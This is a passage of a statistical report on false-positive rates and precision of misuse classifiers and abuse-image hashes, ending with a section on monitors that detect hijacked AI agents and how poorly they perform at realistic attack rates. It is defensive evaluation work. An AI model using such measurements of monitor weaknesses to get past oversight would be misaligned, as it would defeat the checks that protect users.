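Roboflow reports finding two false collisions among 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a general collection. One was between a nail and a ski, the other between a hatchet and a nematode worm. Roboflow counts 2 trillion pairs, but this includes each pair twice, so the rate is about 2 per trillion pairs, some 300 times lower than for faces. With a database of more than about 500,000 fingerprints, the resulting false-match rate per image would still exceed Apple's worst case (own calculation). Two collisions are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that images without faces can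 collide. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no such case, but their set was a seventh of the size and contained only a fiftieth as many pairs.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that CelebA is narrow and that real abuse images may produce somewhat lower error rates. CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits, over 70% of them of white people. They asked organisations with access to abuse images to help with a test, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper. They counted only exact collisions and gave NeuralHash the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Both choices lower their count of false collisions.

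### PhotoDNA and the claim of one in 50 billion

The same paper tests PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash from Microsoft that NCMEC and many online services use. Its fingerprints have 1,152 bits, and two images match if the distance between their fingerprints is below a threshold. Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used two values from earlier research, 150 and 175. Among the unblurred faces, they found 1 false match at 150 and 32 at 175. PhotoDNA missed 24% of similar images at 150 and 18% at 175. Earlier research had found no false matches at either threshold.

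In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 statement by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and found no explanation there of how he had arrived at it. By the rule of three, a test would need about 150 billion independent images and no false positives to support such a rate (own calculation). Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had also listed the number in 2008 as the highest acceptable rate of misclassified images, but that was a requirement for the system, not evidence of its performance.

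Whether the new results contradict the claim depends on whether it refers to comparisons between two images or to single images. If it refers to comparisons, one false match in 20.5 billion pairs is unremarkable, because a test of that size would produce at least one 34% of the time at a true rate of 1 in 50 billion. At that rate, the 32 false matches at the looser threshold would be almost impossible (own calculation). If the claim refers to single images, as the wording of the 2008 requirement suggests, the rate also depends on the size of the database. The paper compares the claim with its own rates of 0.1% to more than 10%, but these grow with the size of the set, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

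### The second hash and human review

Apple had two more safeguards after the threshold. Its servers would check each matching photo with a second perceptual hash, which Apple described as independent of the first. This check was mainly meant to reject images altered to fool NeuralHash, but it would also remove many accidental matches. Apple gave no error rate for it. If it wrongly confirmed one image in a million, and its mistakes were independent of NeuralHash's, the risk from the library of 30-shot bursts would fall from 0.33% to about 3 in a billion, still some 3,000 times higher than one in a trillion (own calculation). However, two hashes that judge an image by its appearance may make some of the same mistakes.

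After that, reviewers would look at the low-resolution copies. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) argued that the threshold keeps false alerts extremely rare and that the review protects harmless users from the police if one occurs. Forsyth, a computer vision researcher at the University of Illinois, had seen Apple's experimental results, but he gave no figures and did not discuss photos that match together.

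His defence works for most bursts, because a reviewer who sees 30 pictures of a birthday cake will not report anyone. It is weaker for bursts of innocent family photographs of children. Apple did not have the original abuse images, so its reviewers could not check whether a photo was the same image as the one in the database. They could only judge whether it looked like child abuse, and with 30 shots of one scene they would be making much the same judgement 30 times.

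Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that a threshold and human review can substantially reduce the effective false-positive rate, but they conclude that using NeuralHash at large scale would probably still flag many innocent users. Their collision counts do not establish this, because the counts leave out the threshold. Their argument about the harms of review is stronger. An account may remain suspended while its owner appeals, and reviewers may see private pictures. The second harm occurs even if reviewers make no mistakes, so it depends on how many accounts they review, not how many they report.

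### Repeated alarms from one account

Operators of misuse classifiers face the same calculation if they suspend an account after a certain number of alarms. Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05% per request, and each account sends 1,000 requests a month. The average harmless account then sets off half an alarm. The table shows how many harmless accounts would reach 5 or 30 alarms in a month under three assumptions that all give the same average rate (own calculation):

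| How the false alarms arise | Accounts with 5 or more | Accounts with 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate for everyone | 0.017% | practically none |
| In runs of five | 9.5% | about 1 in a billion |
| At 20% for one account in 1,000 and 0.03% for the others | 0.10% | 0.10% |

In the second row, false alarms always come in runs of five, as when a user keeps rephrasing a blocked question. Over 500 times as many accounts are wrongly flagged as when false alarms are independent. Raising the threshold reduces that number, and so does counting conversations with an alarm instead of individual alarms.

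Neither remedy works in the third row. One account in 1,000 belongs to someone like a toxicologist, whose ordinary work sets off an alarm on one request in five. Such a user reaches 30 alarms as surely as 5, across many separate conversations. For these accounts, repeated alarms show only that the user works on a sensitive subject, so the operator has to review the accounts or exempt them.

Apple's system was less exposed to this problem. For a customer with 100,000 photos, the false-match rate would have had to be 58 times the assumed rate before the account's error rate exceeded one in a trillion. The margin is smaller for misuse classifiers, whose false-positive rates differed widely between subjects in Shire and Kim's tests.

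An operator can avoid the independence assumption by testing whole accounts. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen harmless accounts is suspended, the upper bound on the rate per account is 0.1%, regardless of how alarms cluster within an account. This bound is much higher than one in a trillion, but it is based on observed accounts.

Shadow deployment offers another check. Among 10,000 harmless accounts like those in the table, about 2 would have five or more alarms if alarms were independent. The specialists would raise that number to about 10, and runs of five would raise it to about 950. Reviewers would first have to remove any real misusers from the count. Apple's encryption would have made this check difficult because, to protect customers' privacy, it prevented the company from counting the matches in any account below the threshold. An innocent account with 10 or 20 matches from a single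 burst would have gone unnoticed.

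## Setting the alarm threshold from the same benign examples

Apple calculated its threshold of 30 matches, but developers of learned classifiers more often choose a threshold by looking at the scores of benign examples. If the highest of 3,000 benign scores is 0.83 and the alarm goes off only above 0.83, the classifier must have no false positives on those 3,000 examples, even if it assigns scores at random.

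The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the developer fixed the threshold before the test, so that a bad classifier could fail it. If the developer used the test examples to choose the threshold, they need either fresh benign examples or a bound that accounts for how they chose it.

### The highest benign score

Suppose the developer wants the true FPR to be at most a, and sets the threshold at the highest of n benign scores. The bound follows in four steps:

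1. Let s be the score that exactly a share a of the benign population exceeds.
2. The true FPR is above a only if the threshold lies below s.
3. The threshold is the highest of the n scores, so it lies below s only if all n scores do.
4. Each score lies below s with probability 1 − a. If the examples are independent, all n do so with probability (1 − a)^n.

For a guarantee of 0.1% with 95% confidence, 0.999^n must be at most 0.05, which takes at least 2,995 examples.

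This is the same formula as for a test without alarms at a fixed threshold, so the rule of three still gives the right number, provided the developer decided in advance to use the highest score and used the examples for nothing else. A developer who sets a threshold this way for ten versions of a classifier, and then keeps the version that detects the most misuse, has had ten chances to get a threshold that is too low. Splitting the permitted 5% error ten ways to account for this raises the bound from 3 / n to 5.3 / n (own calculation). If the classifier was trained on the same examples, it may have learned to give them low scores. No formula of this kind corrects for that, so the developer needs fresh examples.

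A fresh test often produces false alarms even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among 3,000 benign examples, and another 3,000 from the same population are used to test it. The highest of all 6,000 scores is equally likely to fall in either half, so the test will raise at least one false alarm half the time (own calculation). A developer who then raises the threshold above the new scores is setting it at the highest of 6,000 scores. That gives a valid bound of 0.05% on the false-positive rate, but the second 3,000 examples no longer count as a test that the classifier passed.

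By the same symmetry, the average FPR is 1 / (n + 1), because a new benign case is as likely as any of the n old ones to have the highest score and so exceed the threshold. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, point out that the sample size then determines the false-alarm rate, whether or not anyone wanted that rate. They audited intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in records of how programs, files and network connections interact. Several of these detectors raise an alarm at any score above the highest one from a benign validation period. When they set one detector's threshold from only part of its validation data, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the detector and its test scores stayed the same.

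### Allowing some false alarms

A threshold set at the highest score depends on a single example, which may be mislabelled. If one of the 3,000 "benign" messages is really a request for help with a weapon and scores 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the classifier misses most misuse. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that hidden outliers in supposedly clean data often push the false-positive rate well below its target and reduce detection. The opposite can happen if the hidden outliers score lower than the clean cases.

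With more examples, the developer can use a lower score. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, present an "umbrella algorithm" that works with any classifier that produces scores. It trains the classifier on one part of the data, scores a separate set of n benign examples and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. The true FPR then exceeds a with a probability of at most

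Σ C(n, i) · a^i · (1 − a)^(n − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

The algorithm picks the largest k for which this sum is no more than 5%. For k = 1, the sum is (1 − a)^n. The table shows the result for a target of 0.1% (own calculation):

| Benign examples | Threshold | Examples above it | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,994 or fewer | no score is high enough | – | – |
| 2,995 | highest score | 0 | 0% |
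| 10,000 | 5th highest | 4 | 0.04% |
| 30,000 | 21st highest | 20 | 0.067% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 83 | 0.083% |

The observed rate has to be below the target, by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. If a developer set the threshold so that 10 of 10,000 benign examples (0.1%) set off the alarm, the true rate would be above 0.1% about 58% of the time (own calculation). In a simulation of 1,000 data sets with a target of 5%, Tong and colleagues found that about half of the thresholds set this way had a true rate above the target. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several splits of the data, did no better.

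The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, even when some scores are tied. But it requires benign examples drawn independently from the population the classifier will run on, so including variants of the same seed prompt weakens it, just as it weakens an ordinary test.

### Conformal p-values

Instead of a fixed threshold, a developer can give each new case a p-value that compares it with the benign examples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat low scores as suspicious. For a misuse classifier, where high scores are suspicious, their formula becomes

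p = (1 + number of benign examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 benign examples score at least as high as a new message, the message's p-value is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. An alarm that fires whenever the p-value is at most a has an average FPR of at most a. With n benign examples, the p-value is never below 1 / (n + 1), so if a developer with 999 examples sets a below 0.1%, the alarm will never fire.

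A target of 0.1% thus seems to take 999 examples here and 2,995 under the umbrella algorithm. The conformal method needs fewer because its guarantee is an average over all the benign samples that the developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues note that this may not satisfy someone who has only one sample and will use it for every future case. With 999 examples and an alarm at p-values of 0.1%, the true FPR averages 0.1% across samples, but it exceeds 0.1% for 37% of them and 0.3% for 5% (own calculation). A company with an unlucky sample would have too many false alarms until it recalibrated.

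The shared sample also matters when an operator pools p-values to test whether a batch of conversations contains any misuse. Fisher's method, the standard way to pool them, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that in large samples, if the batch is three times as large as the benign sample, a test meant to have a 5% error rate wrongly reports misuse 20.5% of the time.

They address the first problem by raising the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, the guarantee holds for the sample actually drawn and for every threshold at once. The developer can then choose any threshold after looking at the scores, for example the one that best balances false alarms and detection. The correction also makes the bound looser. At 95% confidence, one version puts the bound for a threshold at the highest score at about 6 / n, twice the rule of three (own calculation).

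### Extrapolating beyond the sample

With n benign examples, none of these methods can support a target false-positive rate far below 1 / n. For example, with 10,000 benign examples and a target of 0.001%, even setting the threshold at the highest benign score gives only 9.5% confidence of meeting the target (own calculation). Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, study the reverse problem, keeping the rate of missed cases near zero, and conclude that reaching lower rates requires stronger assumptions about the scores.

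Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, supplies such assumptions. For many distributions, the part above a sufficiently high level u has approximately the same form, called a generalized Pareto distribution. The developer picks u, counts the m benign scores above it, and fits two numbers to the amounts by which they exceed it: a scale β and a shape ξ. The estimated FPR at a threshold t above u is

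(m / n) · (1 + ξ(t − u) / β)^(−1/ξ).

The developer then solves for the t that gives the target rate. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−(t − u)/β), an exponential decline. A positive ξ means a slower decline, and a negative one means scores have an upper limit.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 benign examples score above 4, by 0.5 on average. A sample of 100 typically leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.2 in ξ, which has a large effect on the threshold for a target of 0.001% (own calculation):

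| Shape ξ | Scale β | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

If the developer assumes a shape of zero and the true shape is 0.2, the FPR at the chosen threshold is 0.0066%, almost seven times the target.

Setting u too low includes ordinary scores that do not follow the tail formula, while setting it too high leaves too few scores for a reliable fit (*permApprox*, 2026). *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) describes methods that try a series of values and test the fit at each. Some distributions approach the formula only slowly. Gruffaz and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover one of these, the log-normal, and call their analysis an optimistic scenario.

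The method fails when a separate cluster of benign cases scores high. Suppose one benign conversation in 20,000 comes from a specialist whose work scores about 9. A sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such conversation. The fit then looks excellent and gives a threshold of 7.5, but the true FPR at that threshold is about 0.006%, six times the target (own calculation). Tests of fit can't reveal the problem because they use only the scores in the sample. The rule of three still holds, because its bound of 0.03% requires no assumption about the tail.

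Such clusters are a realistic worry for misuse classifiers, because Shire and Kim's best detector gave many hard negatives near-maximum scores. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) rightly describes a threshold from a fitted tail as "not a certified false-alarm guarantee". There is also little direct evidence at very low rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses the method to monitor data streams and notes that it extends in principle to rates below 1 / n, but checks it only at 1% and 0.1%.

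### Forecasts for language models

The best evidence on how such extrapolation works for language models comes from a different task. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test whether a model would give dangerous answers once it received far more queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They converted these probabilities to a scale on which they expected the tail to decline exponentially, fitted a straight line to the ten highest values and extended it.

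For 19 chemical and biological substances, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the values instead of only the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

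Another of their forecasts is closer to estimating an FPR. They predicted what share of queries would have an elicitation probability above a fixed level, when that share was too small to show up reliably in the sample. The typical error was a factor of about seven with 100 queries and six with 1,000 (calculated here from their logarithmic errors). With errors that large, the true FPR could easily be 0.006% when the forecast is 0.001%. This is accurate enough to decide whether a larger test is worthwhile, but not to promise customers a rate.

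Benign traffic may be harder to forecast than the queries Jones and colleagues used. A language model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instructions, so they are less likely to contain unusual clusters than queries from millions of users. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query between test and deployment, and they acknowledge that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

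### A threshold moved to new data

A threshold can also fail because new data differ from the data used to set it. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *From Tokens to Files* (2026) with a detector that flags computer code if an AI wrote any part of it. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on 2,031 human-written files, for a nominal FPR of 1%. They ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022 and counted every alarm as false.

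The detector comes in four versions. All of them compare how probable each token is under a model trained on AI-written code and one trained on human code. One averages the result over the whole file, while the others first score blocks of 8 lines, blocks of 16 lines or single lines. The table shows their false-positive rates overall and for some of the languages:

| Language | Single lines | 8-line blocks | 16-line blocks | Whole file | Files |
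|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81% | 0.72% | 0.55% | 0.60% | 19,445 |
| JavaScript | 1.67% | 0.84% | 0.68% | 0.86% | 4,545 |
| Java | 0.35% | 0.44% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 3,173 |
| Python | 0.39% | 0.30% | 0.13% | 0.33% | 3,038 |
| C | 0.58% | 1.51% | 2.21% | 0.41% | 1,721 |
| PHP | 0.71% | 0.44% | 0.00% | 1.42% | 1,125 |
| Dart | 1.18% | 3.53% | 4.31% | 0.00% | 255 |
| Objective-C | 3.29% | 1.41% | 0.94% | 1.88% | 213 |
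| Kotlin | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 154 |

Overall, the threshold transferred well. About 20 of the 2,031 original files scored above it, which supports an upper bound of about 1.4% (own calculation), and all four versions stayed below 1%. But the version with the lowest overall rate, which uses 16-line blocks, has the highest rate for any single language. It flagged 11 of the 255 Dart files. If its true rate for Dart were 0.55%, the chance of so many alarms would be less than one in a million (own calculation), assuming the files are independent, which files from the same project may not be.

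Nobody could have predicted the problem languages from the overall rate or from another version's results. The whole-file version flagged 1.42% of the PHP files and none of the Dart files, while the 16-line version flagged no PHP files. The zeros for Kotlin are weak evidence, since 154 files without an alarm give an upper bound of 1.9% on the false-positive rate (own calculation).

The false-positive rate also depends on what the threshold is chosen to optimise. When Xu and colleagues chose thresholds to maximise accuracy on the development files, the false-positive rates on the older code rose to between 4.7% and 10%. Accuracy on a set with equal numbers of human and AI-written files gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is unsuitable for a classifier of rare misuse, where almost all inputs are benign.

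## How the rarity of misuse decides what an alarm means

A classifier's threshold sets its detection rate and false-positive rate, but its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, also depends on how common misuse is. If a developer moves the classifier to a service with less misuse, a larger share of its alarms will be false, even if its false-positive rate stays the same.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

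Suppose a share b of N cases is misuse. A classifier with detection rate d and false-positive rate f raises N · b · d correct alarms and N · (1 − b) · f false ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that an alarm is correct:

odds after an alarm = b / (1 − b) × d / f.

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The first factor is the odds of misuse before the alarm. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely an alarm is under misuse than under benign use. Precision is odds / (1 + odds), using the odds after the alarm.

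For example, suppose one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, and a classifier detects 90% of misuse with an FPR of 0.1%. A million conversations then include 10 cases of misuse, of which it catches 9, and 999,990 benign conversations, of which it flags about 1,000. The alarm multiplies the odds of misuse by 900, yet 99% of alarms are false. The table shows the precision for other base rates and FPRs, always with a detection rate of 90% (own calculation):

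| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.001% | FPR 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |

When misuse is rare, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of the base rate to the FPR, so the same values recur along the diagonals. If the two rates are equal and the classifier detects 90% of misuse, about 47% of alarms are correct. Detecting all misuse would raise precision only to 50%, while cutting the FPR tenfold instead would raise it to 90%.

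A conversation that sets off no alarm is almost certainly benign. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, its chance of being misuse is about one in a million (own calculation). But this is weak evidence of a good classifier, since 99.999% of all conversations are benign.

### Axelsson's intrusion detectors

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson considered a small network with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records. If 10 records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day and the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

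With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the network would have about one false alarm a day. A detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% of them would have a precision of 58%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones, so precision would be about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its false-alarm rate than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

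In a journal version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he compared published test results with the required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though the best came close. He suspected that the largest of these tests was too easy for the detectors, because its harmless background traffic did not vary between training and testing.

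Axelsson acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more log records and intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same pace. Similarly, if an AI service's harmless users increase tenfold while the number of attackers stays the same, the base rate falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, and a precision of 8.3% falls to 0.9% (own calculation).

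### How large a test has to be

A test that produces no false alarms may still leave precision almost unknown. Anthropic's nuclear classifier raised none in its test, but the test probably had only about 80 benign prompts, so the FPR could be as high as 3.7%. If one conversation in 100,000 were misuse, precision could be anywhere from about 0.026%, at that FPR, to 100%, at an FPR of zero. Uncertainty about the detection rate hardly affects this range, because a rate of 90% instead of the measured 94.8% would lower the bottom only to 0.024% (own calculation).

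A developer can avoid this by starting from the precision they need. Solving Bayes' rule for the FPR gives the highest rate compatible with a target precision P:

f = b / (1 − b) × d × (1 − P) / P.

For half of all alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 90%, the FPR can be at most 9 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 330,000 independent benign cases without a false alarm. The table gives the number for other targets, again with 90% detection (own calculation):

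| Base rate | Precision of at least 10% | At least 50% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36 | 330 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 370 | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,700 | 33,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37,000 | 330,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 370,000 | 3.3 million | 30 million |

For a precision of 50%, the benign test set must be about as large as a sample of real traffic in which the classifier would catch three cases of misuse. This is a minimum size, as with any test based on the rule of three.

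The calculation from Bayes' rule is most useful before launch. After launch, reviewers can estimate precision directly by labelling a random sample of alarms, without knowing the base rate or the FPR.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Operators rarely know how common misuse is, because measuring it would require a detector that misses little of it. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, therefore recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. Their example is a hypothetical defence against callers who impersonate someone with AI-generated video or speech. It stops 90% of attacks and intervenes in 1% of legitimate calls, so its precision falls from 47.6% to 0.9% as attacks fall from 1% to 0.01% of calls.

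An alternative is to report the base rate at which an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong:

b = f / (f + d).

A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% breaks even, with as many true alarms as false ones, at a base rate of about 1 in 900. Readers can judge whether misuse is more common than that. For the nuclear classifier, the upper bound on the FPR gives a break-even base rate of 3.7%, or 1 in 27 (own calculation). The test therefore supports trusting an individual alarm only if misuse is extraordinarily common in the user population.

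The flag rate also limits precision, which cannot exceed the base rate of misuse divided by the flag rate, even if the classifier detects all misuse. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production system, precision could be at most 2% if misuse made up 1 in 100,000 queries, but the flag rate would not limit precision if misuse made up 1 in 2,000 or more (own calculation).

Classifiers can be compared fairly even when the base rate is unknown. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check the references in scientific papers, points out that the tool with the higher ratio of detection rate to FPR has the higher precision at any base rate. But the best tool may still be too unreliable to use. When 2% of references are faulty, 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. An alarm from it only doubles the odds that a reference is faulty (own calculation).

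The same study found that published counts were in the wrong unit. In one count, 53 of 4,841 conference papers had problems, but the share of references that are faulty is much lower than the share of papers with at least one faulty reference. An operator can make the same mistake by combining the share of accounts that misuse a service with a classifier's FPR per message.

Ho and colleagues add that restricting checks to high-value decisions can raise the base rate and therefore precision. Precision rises only if the restriction removes false alarms. Suppose a nuclear classifier runs only on conversations about nuclear topics, which make up 0.1% of traffic and contain all the nuclear misuse. The base rate among these conversations is 1,000 times higher than in all traffic. But if all the classifier's false alarms already came from them, the FPR is also about 1,000 times higher, and precision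 stays the same (own calculation).

### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does, which makes detectors look better than they are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

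The three researchers then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic records of agents using tools such as email and banking software. The test pool contained 831 attacked sessions and 825 others, of which 225 were hard negatives. For the detectors they trained themselves, they set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. For this test, they used the monitor's own rule for raising alarms.

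They measured how well each detector ranks sessions with the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attacked session gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The last column of the table is own calculation, except for the first row:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | FPR | Precision if 2% are attacks | Precision if 0.1% are attacks |
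|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools used and general behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 1.5% |
| Words in the record | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% (at least 77%) | 100% (at least 14%) |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

In the test pool, where half of the sessions were attacks, about 80% of the first detector's alarms were correct (own calculation). If only 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, with 12 false alarms for every correct one. The AUROC would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on the base rate.

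The word-based detector flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, so its measured precision was 100%, but the researchers rightly give a lower bound as well. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that bound would be about 0.2% (own calculation). The detector had also learned quirks of the data. For example, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training records but only 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a second collection made from recorded agent runs, the detector ranked sessions no better than chance.

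The choice of harmless sessions also affected precision. The first detector flagged 12% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. With an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. With only ordinary harmless sessions, precision would fall by the same amount if the attack rate dropped from 2% to about 0.6% (own calculation). Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a precision figure means little unless the evaluator describes the harmless sessions used to calculate it.

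With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 31% of the harmless sessions in AgentDrift but only 3.8% of those in AgentDojo. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 5.4% at the AgentDrift rate and 32% at the AgentDojo rate. The 32% estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 59%, partly because AgentDojo provided only 392 harmless sessions.

### Alarms that trigger a second check

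Low precision can be acceptable if a false alarm does little harm. In the earlier example with 9 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, banning every flagged user makes sense only if stopping one misuser is worth banning 111 innocent people. If an alarm sends the conversation to a second model instead, 111 unnecessary model calls for each misuser stopped are easy to justify when the harm is serious. Ho and colleagues make a similar distinction between asking someone to call back before a large transfer and blocking routine calls.

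Developers use this when they put a cheap classifier in front of a better one. Cunningham and colleagues explain that their first stage can flag a larger share of traffic because the system escalates those exchanges instead of refusing them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google system that passes cases with scores between two thresholds to a more expensive language model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, the system passes on about 8% of traffic and beats the expensive model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If one case in 100,000 were misuse, at most one in 8,000 of the cases passed on would be misuse (own calculation), but the others would only take up computing time.

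The cost of the second check limits how many false alarms the first stage can raise. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-stage screening for attacks on websites, estimates that its cheaper first-stage model would cost about $93,000 a year for ten million requests a day. If that model escalates 5% of benign traffic, the second stage costs more than the first once each examination costs more than $0.0005. If it escalates 0.1%, that threshold rises to $0.03. For a human review that costs $1, the two stages would cost the same at a false-positive rate of about 1 in 39,000 (own calculation), so a first stage that raises few enough false alarms for an automated second check may still raise far too many for human review.

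### If people review every alarm

One might object that base rates do not matter if someone reviews every alarm before anything happens to the user. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. Reviewers confirm 95% of the correct alarms, but also 1% of the false ones. The table shows the results for one day (own calculation):

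| Base rate | Alarms to review | Misuse cases confirmed | Innocent cases confirmed | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,990 | 8,550 | 100 | 98.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,899 | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,090 | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,009 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in every row, but at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, most of the cases they confirm as misuse are benign. Reviewers have a false-positive rate, just as the classifier does, so Bayes' rule applies again to their decisions. A 1% error rate is probably optimistic, because the false alarms that reach reviewers are the benign conversations that look most like misuse.

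Rarer misuse does not make the workload much smaller. Even at one case in a million, reviewers have to read about 10,000 conversations a day. A team of 20 people who each review 100 alarms a day could handle 2,000. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, if they picked alarms at random, they would see only about 18 of the 90 misuse cases the classifier had caught, and the system's detection rate would fall from 90% to less than 18% (own calculation). Reviewing the highest scores first would help if those alarms were more often correct, but hard negatives can also have very high scores.

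Reviewers may also become less careful when almost every alarm is false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but he cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, and concludes that most people would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. He also repeats security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. This evidence is indirect, and reviewers whose only job is to read flagged conversations may stay more alert than a plant operator with other duties.

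*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, but that a detector is useless if nobody responds to it. An operator who relies on human review can measure how well it works by planting known misuse and known benign cases among the alarms. The share of planted misuse that reviewers miss is the detection lost to review, and the share of planted benign cases they confirm as misuse is their false-positive rate. The rule of three applies to this rate too, provided the planted benign cases are as hard to judge as real false alarms.

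## Combining several signals

If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 900 still leaves a 99% chance that the flagged conversation is benign. A second signal can settle the question or add almost no information, depending mostly on whether the two signals produce false positives on the same benign conversations.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule in odds form extends to several signals by multiplication:

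odds after all signals = b / (1 − b) × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_m.

Here b is again the base rate. L_j, the likelihood ratio of signal j, is d_j / f_j if the signal fires and (1 − d_j) / (1 − f_j) if it doesn't. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so an operator can also give each signal a score of log L_j and add the scores.

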